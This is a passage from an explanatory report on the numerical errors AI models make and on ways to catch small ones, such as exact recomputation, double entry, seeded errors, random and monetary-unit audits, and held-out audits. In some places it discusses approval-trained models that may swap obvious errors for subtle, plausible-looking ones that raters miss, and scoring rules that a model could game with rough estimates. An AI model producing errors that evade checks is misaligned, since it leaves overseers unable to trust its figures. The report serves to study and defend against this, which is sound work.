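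ORCA recorded almost no unit errors, whereas scale errors were common in the tasks using company filings. This is probably because an everyday question usually states its units next to the numbers, while a filing may state them somewhere else.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Most mistakes were of two kinds. In a carrying error, the model carries a one when it shouldn't, or fails to carry one when it should. In a misalignment error, it shifts one of the numbers before adding. For example, shifting 555,555 one place to the left before adding 123,456 gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011.

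Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly carrying errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made mostly misalignment errors. Carrying errors usually left the answer looking almost right, and misalignment errors changed many more digits. But a carrying error can be negligible or quite large in value, depending on which digit it affects.

GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three and was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. This suggests that some of its misalignment errors came from how it splits numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer errors of any kind when it could run code. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't run code or copied the result incorrectly. A developer could change the size of a model's errors by changing how it reads digits or letting it run code.

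### AI and human analysts with the same data

In one financial research task, AI produced fewer extreme results than people did. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, gave GPT-5.2 the same instructions that 164 human research teams had received in an earlier project. Each team had estimated six annual trends, such as the change in clients' share of trading volume, from 720 million trades in European stock index futures. The data were confidential, so the model wrote code from a description of them, and the three researchers ran it on their own computers. They obtained results from 158 runs.

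In a post also called *AI "Errors"*, Menkveld summarises one result as "You can tell it's AI. No left tail." Some human estimates were below −100,000% a year, and no AI estimate was nearly that low.

These figures are recalculations of the teams' original estimates. The researchers identified the main choices in each analysis, such as whether to use daily or annual data, and recalculated every estimate using the closest combination of listed choices. For the trend in market efficiency, the 10th percentile of the recalculated estimates was about −13,900% for humans and −3.1% for AI.

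Huang and colleagues attribute the extreme human estimates mainly to teams that used daily data and measured the trend as an average relative change. Compounding the daily changes over a year can bias the result strongly downwards. About a third of the human teams analysed market efficiency with daily data, and 58% used average relative change. All 158 AI runs fitted a linear trend instead, and only two used daily data.

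The AI estimates lacked this tail because the model always avoided one method, not because someone had noticed implausible results and rejected them. The model may have learned to prefer linear trends from training on approval or from textbooks and papers. Menkveld calls this a "benevolent" AI error because the model differed from people by avoiding a bias.

AI looks worse in the originally reported estimates. The AI estimates contained fewer extremes than the human ones for most of the six trends, but not for the share of client trades executed as market orders. For this trend, a tenth of the AI estimates were above 120% a year, and the highest was 981%. Only a tenth of the human estimates were above 1%. A share can't exceed 100%, so it can't more than double every year for long. A simple plausibility check should have caught these results.

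When the researchers recalculated this trend from the listed choices, even the highest AI estimate was slightly below zero. The listed choices therefore don't explain the extreme values, which may have come from mistakes in the code or the units.

The comparison also has no correct answers to measure errors against. Huang and colleagues use "AI error" to mean a difference between the AI and human results, and accept that the human results may be wrong. O'Donovan (2026), in discussion slides on *AI "Errors"*, adds that repeated runs of one model should vary less than the work of many different people. Huang and colleagues found similar choices in three other OpenAI models but didn't test models from other developers.

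O'Donovan also mentions that, after four stages of peer review in the original project, the range containing the middle half of the human estimates had narrowed by 47%, and the range containing the middle 80% by 68%. We would expect the wider range to narrow more if reviewers challenged extreme estimates more often than moderate ones. But the teams may also have changed their methods for other reasons, and without the true trends we can't tell how much closer the estimates came to them.

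### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

A model can also avoid a numerical error by declining to answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied 32 models that OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project released between 2020 and 2023. They compared early "raw" models with later ones trained to follow instructions, often with human feedback. The later models gave more correct answers, but they also gave more wrong ones because they declined much less often.

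One test used 3,142 additions of numbers with up to 100 digits, each worded in 15 ways. Some models could add numbers of 50 digits or more but failed on much easier problems. For example, a model might get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong but "3913 + 92 =" right. A user who had seen the model solve harder problems would have little reason to check the easier one.

In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether models' answers were correct. People rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions, which they could work out themselves. They often accepted wrong answers to harder questions, even though they could tell the questions were difficult. The researchers graded additions only as correct, incorrect or avoided, so the results don't show whether people missed small errors more often than large ones.

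The results also don't show that human feedback caused the increase in wrong answers. The BigScience models followed the same pattern, even though their developers had trained them on many example tasks rather than on human feedback. When raw models "avoided" a question, they often produced text that wasn't an answer. Any training that teaches a model to respond to questions will reduce this kind of avoidance, and some of the new responses will be wrong.

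More recent results suggest that whether a model declines to answer depends partly on the prompt. In ORCA, refusals made up 0.6% of the errors. But when Nandula asked for figures that were missing from the supplied pages and said "not found" was an acceptable answer, the models gave that answer 78% to 100% of the time. Bie and colleagues found that newer models still gave wrong sums for long additions when asked for just the answer.

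### What comparing a model before and after training would add

None of these studies isolates how training on approval affects errors, because the models also differ in ability. In *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026), small models failed to convert figures to the requested units, while large models' typical failures included mishandling cumulative figures and using the wrong formula. *FinChain* (2025) found that stronger models made mostly arithmetic and conceptual mistakes, whereas weaker ones also made many formatting errors and invented steps. A newer model that makes fewer scale errors may just be better at reading tables.

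The same model can make fewer errors under different settings. When Nandula raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to high, the number of wrong answers that passed the check fell from 112 to 56.

Training can also change the size of errors without relying on human approval. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) compared a standard training objective with one designed for numbers on a set of school mathematics problems.

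| Type of answer | Standard objective | Objective for numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 726 | 762 |
| Within 1, or within 1% | 32 | 41 |
| Wrong by a power of ten | 16 | 10 |
| Otherwise wrong by 50% or more | 331 | 283 |

Large errors became less common and very small ones slightly more common. The stronger version of selective removal predicts this pattern, but no raters were involved. Someone who had only the two finished models could easily attribute the difference to human feedback.

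Researchers need data on the same model immediately before and after feedback training to rule out such explanations, because training can have different effects and still produce the same error rates in the released model. Suppose 2% of a released model's answers contain a 10% error, and 1% contain a tenfold error. If the rates before feedback training were 6% and 3%, training cut both by two thirds. If they were 1% and 10%, training removed most of the tenfold errors but doubled the number of small ones.

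Following individual questions would be even more useful. Suppose the model made tenfold errors on 100 questions before feedback training. If it later answered most of them correctly, it probably became better at the calculation. If most of its later answers were wrong by 10%, that would be direct evidence of substitution. It might also decline to answer, or make the same tenfold errors with a better explanation. A model's answers vary between attempts, so researchers would need several answers to each question from before and after training.

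The version before feedback training should already be able to follow instructions. If researchers started with a raw model, they couldn't separate the effects of feedback from those of learning to answer at all. Both versions should also have the same prompts, tools and reasoning limits.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) shows that such comparisons are practical, though it measured how often models erred, not by how much. Zhou and colleagues also published their models' responses, including those of three Meta models before and after training that included RLHF. Anyone could use these responses to calculate the relative errors of the wrong sums. But Meta also trained the later versions on example answers, so a change in error size might not come from RLHF.

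Developers could make a better comparison, because RLHF normally starts from a model that already follows instructions. They could test the model on the same numerical questions before and after RLHF, and publish the errors by size. They would also need to disclose whether they used exact checks as well as human approval during training.

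## Evaluation designs that catch small errors

Developers and reviewers can catch small errors by comparing figures exactly instead of judging whether they look plausible. They can also measure how many errors of each size a check misses, and account for the ones it misses. Both approaches take time, and both can fail while the results still appear free of errors.

### Recomputation and the tolerance rule

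A program that recalculates a figure can require an exact match, but many programs allow a margin because correct answers can differ slightly through rounding or measurement. For questions about charts the usual margin is 5%. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) still uses this rule, which accepts an answer if

|y − ŷ| / |y| ≤ 0.05,

where y is the correct answer and ŷ is the model's.

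If the program allows a 5% tolerance and the correct total is 1,000, it accepts any answer from 950 to 1,050. It rejects every answer that is off by more than 5%, but gives full marks to an answer of 1,040. The developer can't detect that 4% error by adding more questions to the test.

A 5% margin is reasonable when a model has to judge the height of an unlabelled bar, which nobody can read exactly, but much less reasonable when the number is printed. *EvoChart* (2024) points out that ChartQA, an earlier set of chart questions, applied the margin to every numerical answer, including years. Under that rule, 2008 counts as correct when the true year is 1995. *EvoChart* therefore allows the margin only for values that the chart does not print, and *ChartQAPro* (2025) requires an exact match for years.

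Errors within an accepted margin can also grow in later calculations. For the company with revenue of $100 million and costs of $96 million, understating costs by 4% would stay within a 5% margin but nearly double the calculated profit.

*WirelessBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on wireless network problems, gave GPT-4o a score of 68.0% under its tolerant rule and 51.8% when answers had to be within 0.1%. It defends the tolerant rule on the grounds that exact matching lumps harmless imprecision together with dangerous errors of unit or scale. A single exact score does have this problem, but a developer can separate the two kinds of error by scoring the same answers at several tolerances, as *ChartAgent* (2025) did with six levels from 0.1% to 15%. The difference between two neighbouring scores is the share of answers whose errors fall between those two tolerances. Scoring this way takes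 almost no extra work and would supply the error sizes that most studies of released models leave out.

Strict grading can fail answers that are almost right. In *VADE* (2026), a test based on professional financial work, one correct answer was 86.634%, which rounds to 86.63%. Grok 4.6 wrote 86.64% and failed. But borderline cases like this, along with slips in formatting and page references, made up only 2.8% of failed answers.

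A sensible tolerance is based on the precision of the answer. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) asked how much the net outlays of one US Census Bureau account had changed between 1979 and 1980. The answer is 9.11%, and the scorer accepted 9.1054 to 9.1146. In 8 of 30 attempts, agents answered 9.13 because they had copied a subtotal from the government's own accounts that is about $10,000 lower than the sum of the rows above it. Their answer was off by only 0.2% in relative terms, so a 1% tolerance would have accepted it. Tracing the subtotal to its source would not have revealed the mistake either, because the source was wrong and only adding up the rows could show that.

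More often the source is right and the model has copied the wrong part of it. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, asked three AI agents 540 questions about company filings and checked each number in their reports. These are some of the agents' mistakes:

| What the agent did | Stated | Correct | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave one firm's shares as its whole group's | 256 | 2,854,645 | −99.99% |
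| Gave one firm's shares as its whole group's | 23,240,649 | 28,526,203 | −19% |
| Gave first-quarter debt as year-end debt | 7,832 | 9,227 | −15% |
| Gave part of a company's current debt as all of it | 4,892 | 4,955 | −1.3% |

Every number in the second column appears in a filing, so a program that only looks for the number in the source would accept all four, whatever their size. Errors of this type, which Zhu and colleagues call "right number, wrong account", made up 68% to 82% of the claims that failed any of their checks. The category includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, and without those cases the share is still 54% to 72%. The program therefore has to compare the company, item, period, unit and scope as well as the digits.

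### Deriving the figure before seeing it

In independent derivation, the checker gets the question and the sources but not the model's figure. The checker works out an answer, and a program compares it with the model's. The model's figure can't bias the checker's estimate, and the program flags a mismatch in the last digit as reliably as one in the first. The blank confirmation requests that auditors send to customers work the same way.

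The best evidence comes from double entry, in which people type the same data twice and a program lists the differences. Maxim, Curtis and colleagues (2015), in *Double Entry*, planted errors in a data file and asked 101 students to find and correct them using the 20 original sheets. Compared with students who entered the data again, those who checked the file against the sheets by eye left 2.4 times as many errors, and those who listened while someone read the sheets aloud left 4.7 times as many. Double entry took 45% longer than checking by eye.

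The advantage was far larger in Barchard and Pace's experiment, where checking by eye was not significantly better than not checking. Their participants had typed the data themselves, which may explain some of the difference, since people may expect their own work to be right.

Maxim and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which double entry detected 69.0% of errors and reading aloud with a partner detected 39.9%. Even two independent rounds of reading aloud would catch only about 64%, and a second round by the same pair would probably not be independent.

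None of these results sort the errors by size, so they don't show directly that double entry flattens the detection curve.

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, combined results from papers published between 1978 and 2008:

| Method | Share of values that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Double entry | 0.14% |
| Single entry | 0.29% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% |
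| Extracting data from medical records | 6.57% |

Double entry, in which two people type the same data, halves a typing error rate that is already low. Extracting data from records, where a person has to find the right value and interpret it, is more than 20 times as error-prone as typing. Answering questions from documents, as a model does, is much closer to extraction. Typing the same figure twice would not help if both typists took it from the wrong column, so the second derivation has to start from the original documents.

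The two entries can also lose their independence when someone corrects mismatches between them. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, an experiment with 412 students, double entry was again the most accurate method. But when students using it left errors, they had always made the two entries match, sometimes by changing a correct value to a wrong one. The study suggests having a new person resolve mismatches. Using different people matters less for the initial entries. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which examined four drug trials, cites evidence that double entry remains superior whether one person enters the data twice or two people enter it once each.

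Having a second model derive the same figures can reduce the labour of checking AI output. Suppose the first model gets 2% of 1,000 figures wrong and the second gets 5% wrong, with independent errors. They will disagree on about 69 figures, including about 20 that the first model got wrong. A person then checks those 69 figures against the sources instead of all 1,000.

The models will not be fully independent. Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by a Claude model (*When Does a Second Model Help?*). Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest other model, so the gain may have come more from the second reviewer's ability than from using a different model. A cheaper model from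 another developer did no better than Claude. Song's reviewers also checked the finished work instead of deriving it again themselves, and probably few of the planted errors were numerical slips.

Two derivations can agree because both follow the same faulty instructions. Zhu and colleagues had a programmer rebuild their answer key from its written rules without seeing the original code, and 443 of 444 sampled answers matched. They point out that this confirms that the code follows the rules, but not that the rules are a correct reading of the filings.

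### Planting errors of known size

Evaluators can estimate how much a check misses by planting errors and counting how many it finds. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) describes the calculation for software. Testers who find a certain share of the planted faults have probably found about the same share of the real ones, provided the planted faults are representative of the real ones.

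If a reviewer finds 20 of 100 small seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%. If the same review turns up 6 real small errors, about 6/0.2 = 30 existed and 24 remain. The interval for the detection rate alone gives a range of 21 to 45 real errors. Finding 6 was also partly luck, so the true number could be from about 13 to 70.

The seeded errors need to come in several sizes, with each size counted separately, because pooling them hides how much more often reviewers miss small errors than large ones. Suppose the reviewer also finds 90 of 100 large seeded errors and 9 real large errors.

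| | Seeds found | Real errors found | Estimated total | Estimated to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 of 100 | 6 | 30 | 24 |
| Large | 90 of 100 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Both, calculated separately | – | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Both, calculated together | 110 of 200 | 15 | 27 | 12 |

Using a single detection rate for all errors would halve the estimate of how many remain and hide the fact that nearly all of them are small. Dividing the count for each error size by that size's detection rate corrects the estimate for differences in detection, though seeding does not make small errors as easy to catch as large ones or remove the errors that remain.

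The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the seeds resemble the real errors. If real small errors are half as easy to find as the seeds, there were 60 of them, not 30. Planting errors by changing digits at random may make them too easy to find, because the change may produce a fraction of a person, for example, or a figure that no longer fits the total below it.

Planted errors are better when they copy mistakes that models really make. The examples in *NumTrace* suggest taking the figure from the previous quarter, a neighbouring row or one member of a group. Each method produces a number in the right format, and the person planting it can record its relative error and choose a mixture of sizes. Some errors should be repeated throughout a document, with the totals adjusted to match, because a consistent error is much harder to see.

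The main drawback is that the method needs many seeds. With 20 small seeds instead of 100, finding 4 of them gives an interval of 8% to 42% for the detection rate, which is too wide to be much use. If the reviewer finds none, the measured rate is zero and can't be used to estimate the number of real errors, which could be very large. The test also needs correct figures among the seeds to measure false alarms, and the reviewer should not know how many seeds there are. Someone must keep a list of the seeds and remove them all before anyone uses the document.

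### Random and value-weighted audits

In a deep audit, a person checks a few outputs thoroughly instead of glancing at all of them. If the auditor chooses the outputs at random, an error's chance of being selected doesn't depend on how odd it looks. And because the auditor recomputes every figure in the sample, small errors are as likely to be found as large ones.

Small errors are also easy to miss because a small sample may not contain any. If 2% of outputs contain a small error, the chance that n random outputs contain none is 0.98ⁿ. A sample of 20 outputs therefore has only a 33% chance of including at least one error, and it takes 149 outputs to raise that chance to 95%. Dividing three by the error rate gives roughly the sample size needed for a 95% chance.

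This assumes that the auditor finds every error in the sample. An auditor who finds only 60% of them must check 249 outputs for the same assurance. Seeding the sample with known errors can show what share an auditor finds.

Random audits find few errors for the effort. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* compared random checks of questionnaires with electronic filters that pick out suspicious entries. Random checks found 1 wrong age in 800, and the filters found 11 in 416, about 20 times the rate. The filters are therefore the better use of time for removing errors. But they are automated plausibility checks, which tend to miss subtle errors, and only a random sample can show how many of those remain.

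Auditors often sample in proportion to money, so larger items are more likely to be checked. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor adds up the stated values of all the items, selects, for example, every 10,000th dollar, and checks the items containing those dollars. An item stated at $5,000 has a 50% chance of selection, and any item of $10,000 or more is certain to be selected. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* traces the method to Kenneth Stringer, an auditor who presented it in 1963 after developing it with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University.

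The same report gives error rates for 55 sets of customer accounts. In the median set, 2.4% of items were wrong, so a random sample of 100 items would contain about two errors. Weighted by money, the median was 4.0%, because larger items were wrong more often. An audit firm had supplied these sets because they contained many errors, so ordinary accounts probably have fewer.

The weakness of the method is that it relies on the stated value, which may be the thing that is wrong. Consider three items that are each really worth $10,000:

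| Stated value | Error | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Ten times too high | 100% |
| $1,000 | Ten times too low | 10% |
| $0 | Left out | 0% |

The method catches every tenfold overstatement of this kind but misses 90% of the tenfold understatements. These misses matter most where errors tend to be understatements. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports that this is usually true of errors in a company's purchases and its debts to suppliers.

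To avoid this, an auditor can weight items by something other than the stated figure, such as last year's value. They can also start from the source documents and check that each item has reached the accounts, which is the only way to find a missing item. For AI output, the natural approach is to weight each figure by how much a decision would change if it were wrong. A vote share of 49.5% deserves a check because it is close to half, even though it is not a large number.

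Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed six large audit firms for *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* and found that monetary unit sampling was the dominant statistical method. Samples ranged from 1 to 200 items, and most had between 10 and 100. All six firms required or encouraged auditors to test every item large enough to exceed the tolerable misstatement by itself.

One firm told Christensen and colleagues that its teams sometimes ignore an error in a sample because it is small. Ignoring such errors defeats the purpose of sampling. Suppose an account totals $50 million, and an auditor selects 50 dollars from it. One of them falls in an item stated at $2,000 that should be $1,800. The error is only $200, but it is 10% of the item's stated value, and each selected dollar represents $1 million of the account. The estimated error in the whole account is therefore $100,000.

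### Help for raters

Raters can recompute figures more quickly when an assistant finds the source of each one and sets out the calculation. This works only if someone splits the answer into claims that can be checked one at a time. For example, "Revenue grew 12% to $5.6 million" contains a growth rate, an amount and, by implication, last year's amount. A rater who judges the sentence as a whole may check only one of them.

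Early work concentrated on written criticism. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. The paper also mentions that more thorough critics tend to invent more problems. A rater who already has trouble telling a 10% error from a correct figure is likely to raise a false alarm when shown an invented criticism.

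To test newer forms of assistance, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. They also built an AI system that split each sentence into claims, searched the web and gave a verdict. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, majority votes among raters were more accurate than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

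They then gave raters different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 difficult sentences:

| Help given | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

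Showing people only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the verdict helped more when the AI was right, but also led people to copy its mistakes. We would expect this if a stated verdict, like a stated figure, moves the checker's own estimate towards it. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% with quoted evidence and majority votes on the difficult sentences.

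The benefit had disappeared when the researchers later tested the same pool of raters, who had become much better at the task. Showing them evidence made no significant difference, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate. A developer who introduces an assistant therefore needs to keep measuring whether it helps. Accuracy in these experiments combines missed errors with false alarms, and Jain and colleagues did not sort numerical errors by size, so the effect on small ones is unknown.

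Splitting work into smaller claims may matter less when the checker is a strong model. *PremiseCheck* (2026), a tool for fact-checking peer reviews, scored 2.7 points higher than GPT-5.5 did when it judged each comment as a whole. That comparison covered only 47 errors, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The records in *NumTrace* suggest a more useful format for checking numbers. For each figure, a rater would see the exact source line beside the company, item, period, unit and scope that the answer claims. A rater who would otherwise accept 7,832 as a plausible debt could then see that the line refers to the first quarter, while the answer refers to the end of the year. The layout still fails if the assistant quotes the wrong document, or if it omits a figure and so leaves the rater with nothing to check.

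### Training on checked answers and auditing with new ones

A reward based on an exact check gives a model no credit for a wrong figure that looks right. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a model trained with a fixed tolerance stopped improving once its errors were roughly the size the tolerance allowed, so the tolerance used in training matters at least as much as the one used in testing.

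Partial credit is a compromise between an exact rule and a tolerant one. *SkillSmith* (2026) improves an AI agent by revising its skills and tools, and scores each numerical answer at five tolerances: zero, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%. An exact answer passes all five and earns 1 point. An answer that is 4% too high passes only at 5% and 10% and earns 0.4. Unlike a single 5% rule, this scoring rewards improving an answer that is already close.

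But partial credit can also favour rough estimates. Suppose an agent can either estimate an answer to within 5% every time, or use an exact method that works 35% of the time and otherwise fails completely. The estimate scores 0.4 on average and the exact method only 0.35. The estimate would score nothing if only exact answers counted. *SkillSmith* avoids this problem in its results by normally reporting accuracy at zero tolerance, although answers within 0.1% do not count as failures while the agent is being improved. Its questions come from OfficeQA, a collection about US Treasury bulletins. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), the harder version from the software company Databricks, also requires strictly correct answers, to match the precision of financial work.

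Exact checks are impossible when nobody knows the answer, so developers will continue to use human approval for those questions. They therefore need a held-out audit, a set of questions and checks that is not used in training. Comparing the sizes of the model's errors before and after training can then reveal a shift towards subtle errors that approval scores would not show.

Developers also have to avoid using the audit for other decisions, such as which version of a model to release. Suppose a developer trains ten versions, each of which makes small errors in 2% of its answers, and audits 500 answers from each. The audits will find an average of 10 errors per version, but typically only five or six in the best one. If the developer releases that version and quotes its audit result, the error rate will seem to have fallen by almost half, although the versions are equally good. The developer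 can avoid this by using one audit to choose a version and a new one to measure it. This takes more work, because each audit needs new questions that someone has answered carefully.

No published experiment seems to have tested a held-out audit as a defence against selective removal, but *NumTrace* shows why the scoring program needs such an audit too. Zhu and colleagues first examined the claims their scoring program had rejected in Claude's answers, and found 18 kinds of scoring mistake. Correcting these mistakes raised the share of Claude's claims that passed the check on meaning from 70.8% to 93.8%, although Claude's answers had not changed. A review of rejected claims cannot find wrong claims that the program accepted.

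They then stopped changing the program and had a financial analyst judge a new sample that included claims the program had passed. The analyst's overall pass rate was close to the program's, at 88.0% compared with 90.6%. But the program had passed 14 of the sampled claims about group holdings, and the analyst judged 11 of those to be wrong. A developer who looked only at rejected answers would have missed these errors.

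### A plan for 200 figures

Suppose an AI system writes a report with 200 figures, 80 taken from source documents and 120 calculated from those, and a reviewer has six hours to check it. Jain and colleagues' raters judged 13 to 25 sentences an hour. At that speed, checking every figure by hand would take 8 to 15 hours, so the reviewer has to choose which figures to check.

| Step | Figures | Minutes |
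|---|---|---|
| Derive the most consequential source figures without looking at the report | 10 | 80 |
| Have a second model derive the other source figures, and settle disagreements | 70 | 90 |
| Audit a random sample of the figures on which the models agree | 20 | 100 |
| Check seeded errors that a colleague has mixed into the sample | 6 | 30 |
| Recalculate the other figures with a program | 120 | 60 |

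The source figures come first because a program that recalculates totals from wrong inputs will confirm wrong totals. The reviewer chooses the first ten by asking which errors would change a decision, whatever the size of the figure. The second step allows 40 minutes to prepare the questions and five minutes for each of about ten disagreements. The models agree on the other 60 figures. In the last step, the reviewer writes the formulas from the report's definitions, not from the system's code, and sets the tolerance at half a unit in the last printed digit.

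Suppose ten of the figures are 10% too high, six of them calculated and four taken from the sources. A reviewer who only read through the report, judging plausibility as precisely as the earlier model assumed, would probably catch at most one of the ten and query about ten correct figures. Under the plan, the program catches the six calculation errors. If the second model repeats one of the four source errors, the reviewer finds the other three in the first two steps. The repeated error is among the 60 agreed figures, and the random sample has a one in three chance of including it.

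A clean sample of 20 figures is weak evidence about a single report. Even if six of the 60 agreed figures were wrong, the sample would miss all six about 8% of the time. The reviewer can learn more by keeping the results and combining them across reports. Eight similar reports would provide 160 audited figures, enough for a 95% chance of including at least one error if 2% of such figures are wrong. They would also provide 48 seeded errors, enough for a rough estimate of how many errors the reviewer misses.

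One error in the sample of 20 suggests about two more among the 40 agreed figures that nobody has checked, so the reviewer should do more than correct it. Checking all 40 would take more than three extra hours, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong figure would do. The reviewer can often save time by finding out why both models made the mistake. If both read a quarterly figure as an annual one, for example, the reviewer can check the other figures from quarterly filings first.

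If the reviewer had only three hours, they could keep the program and the ten most consequential figures, and spend the remaining 40 minutes auditing eight of the other 70 source figures, chosen at random.
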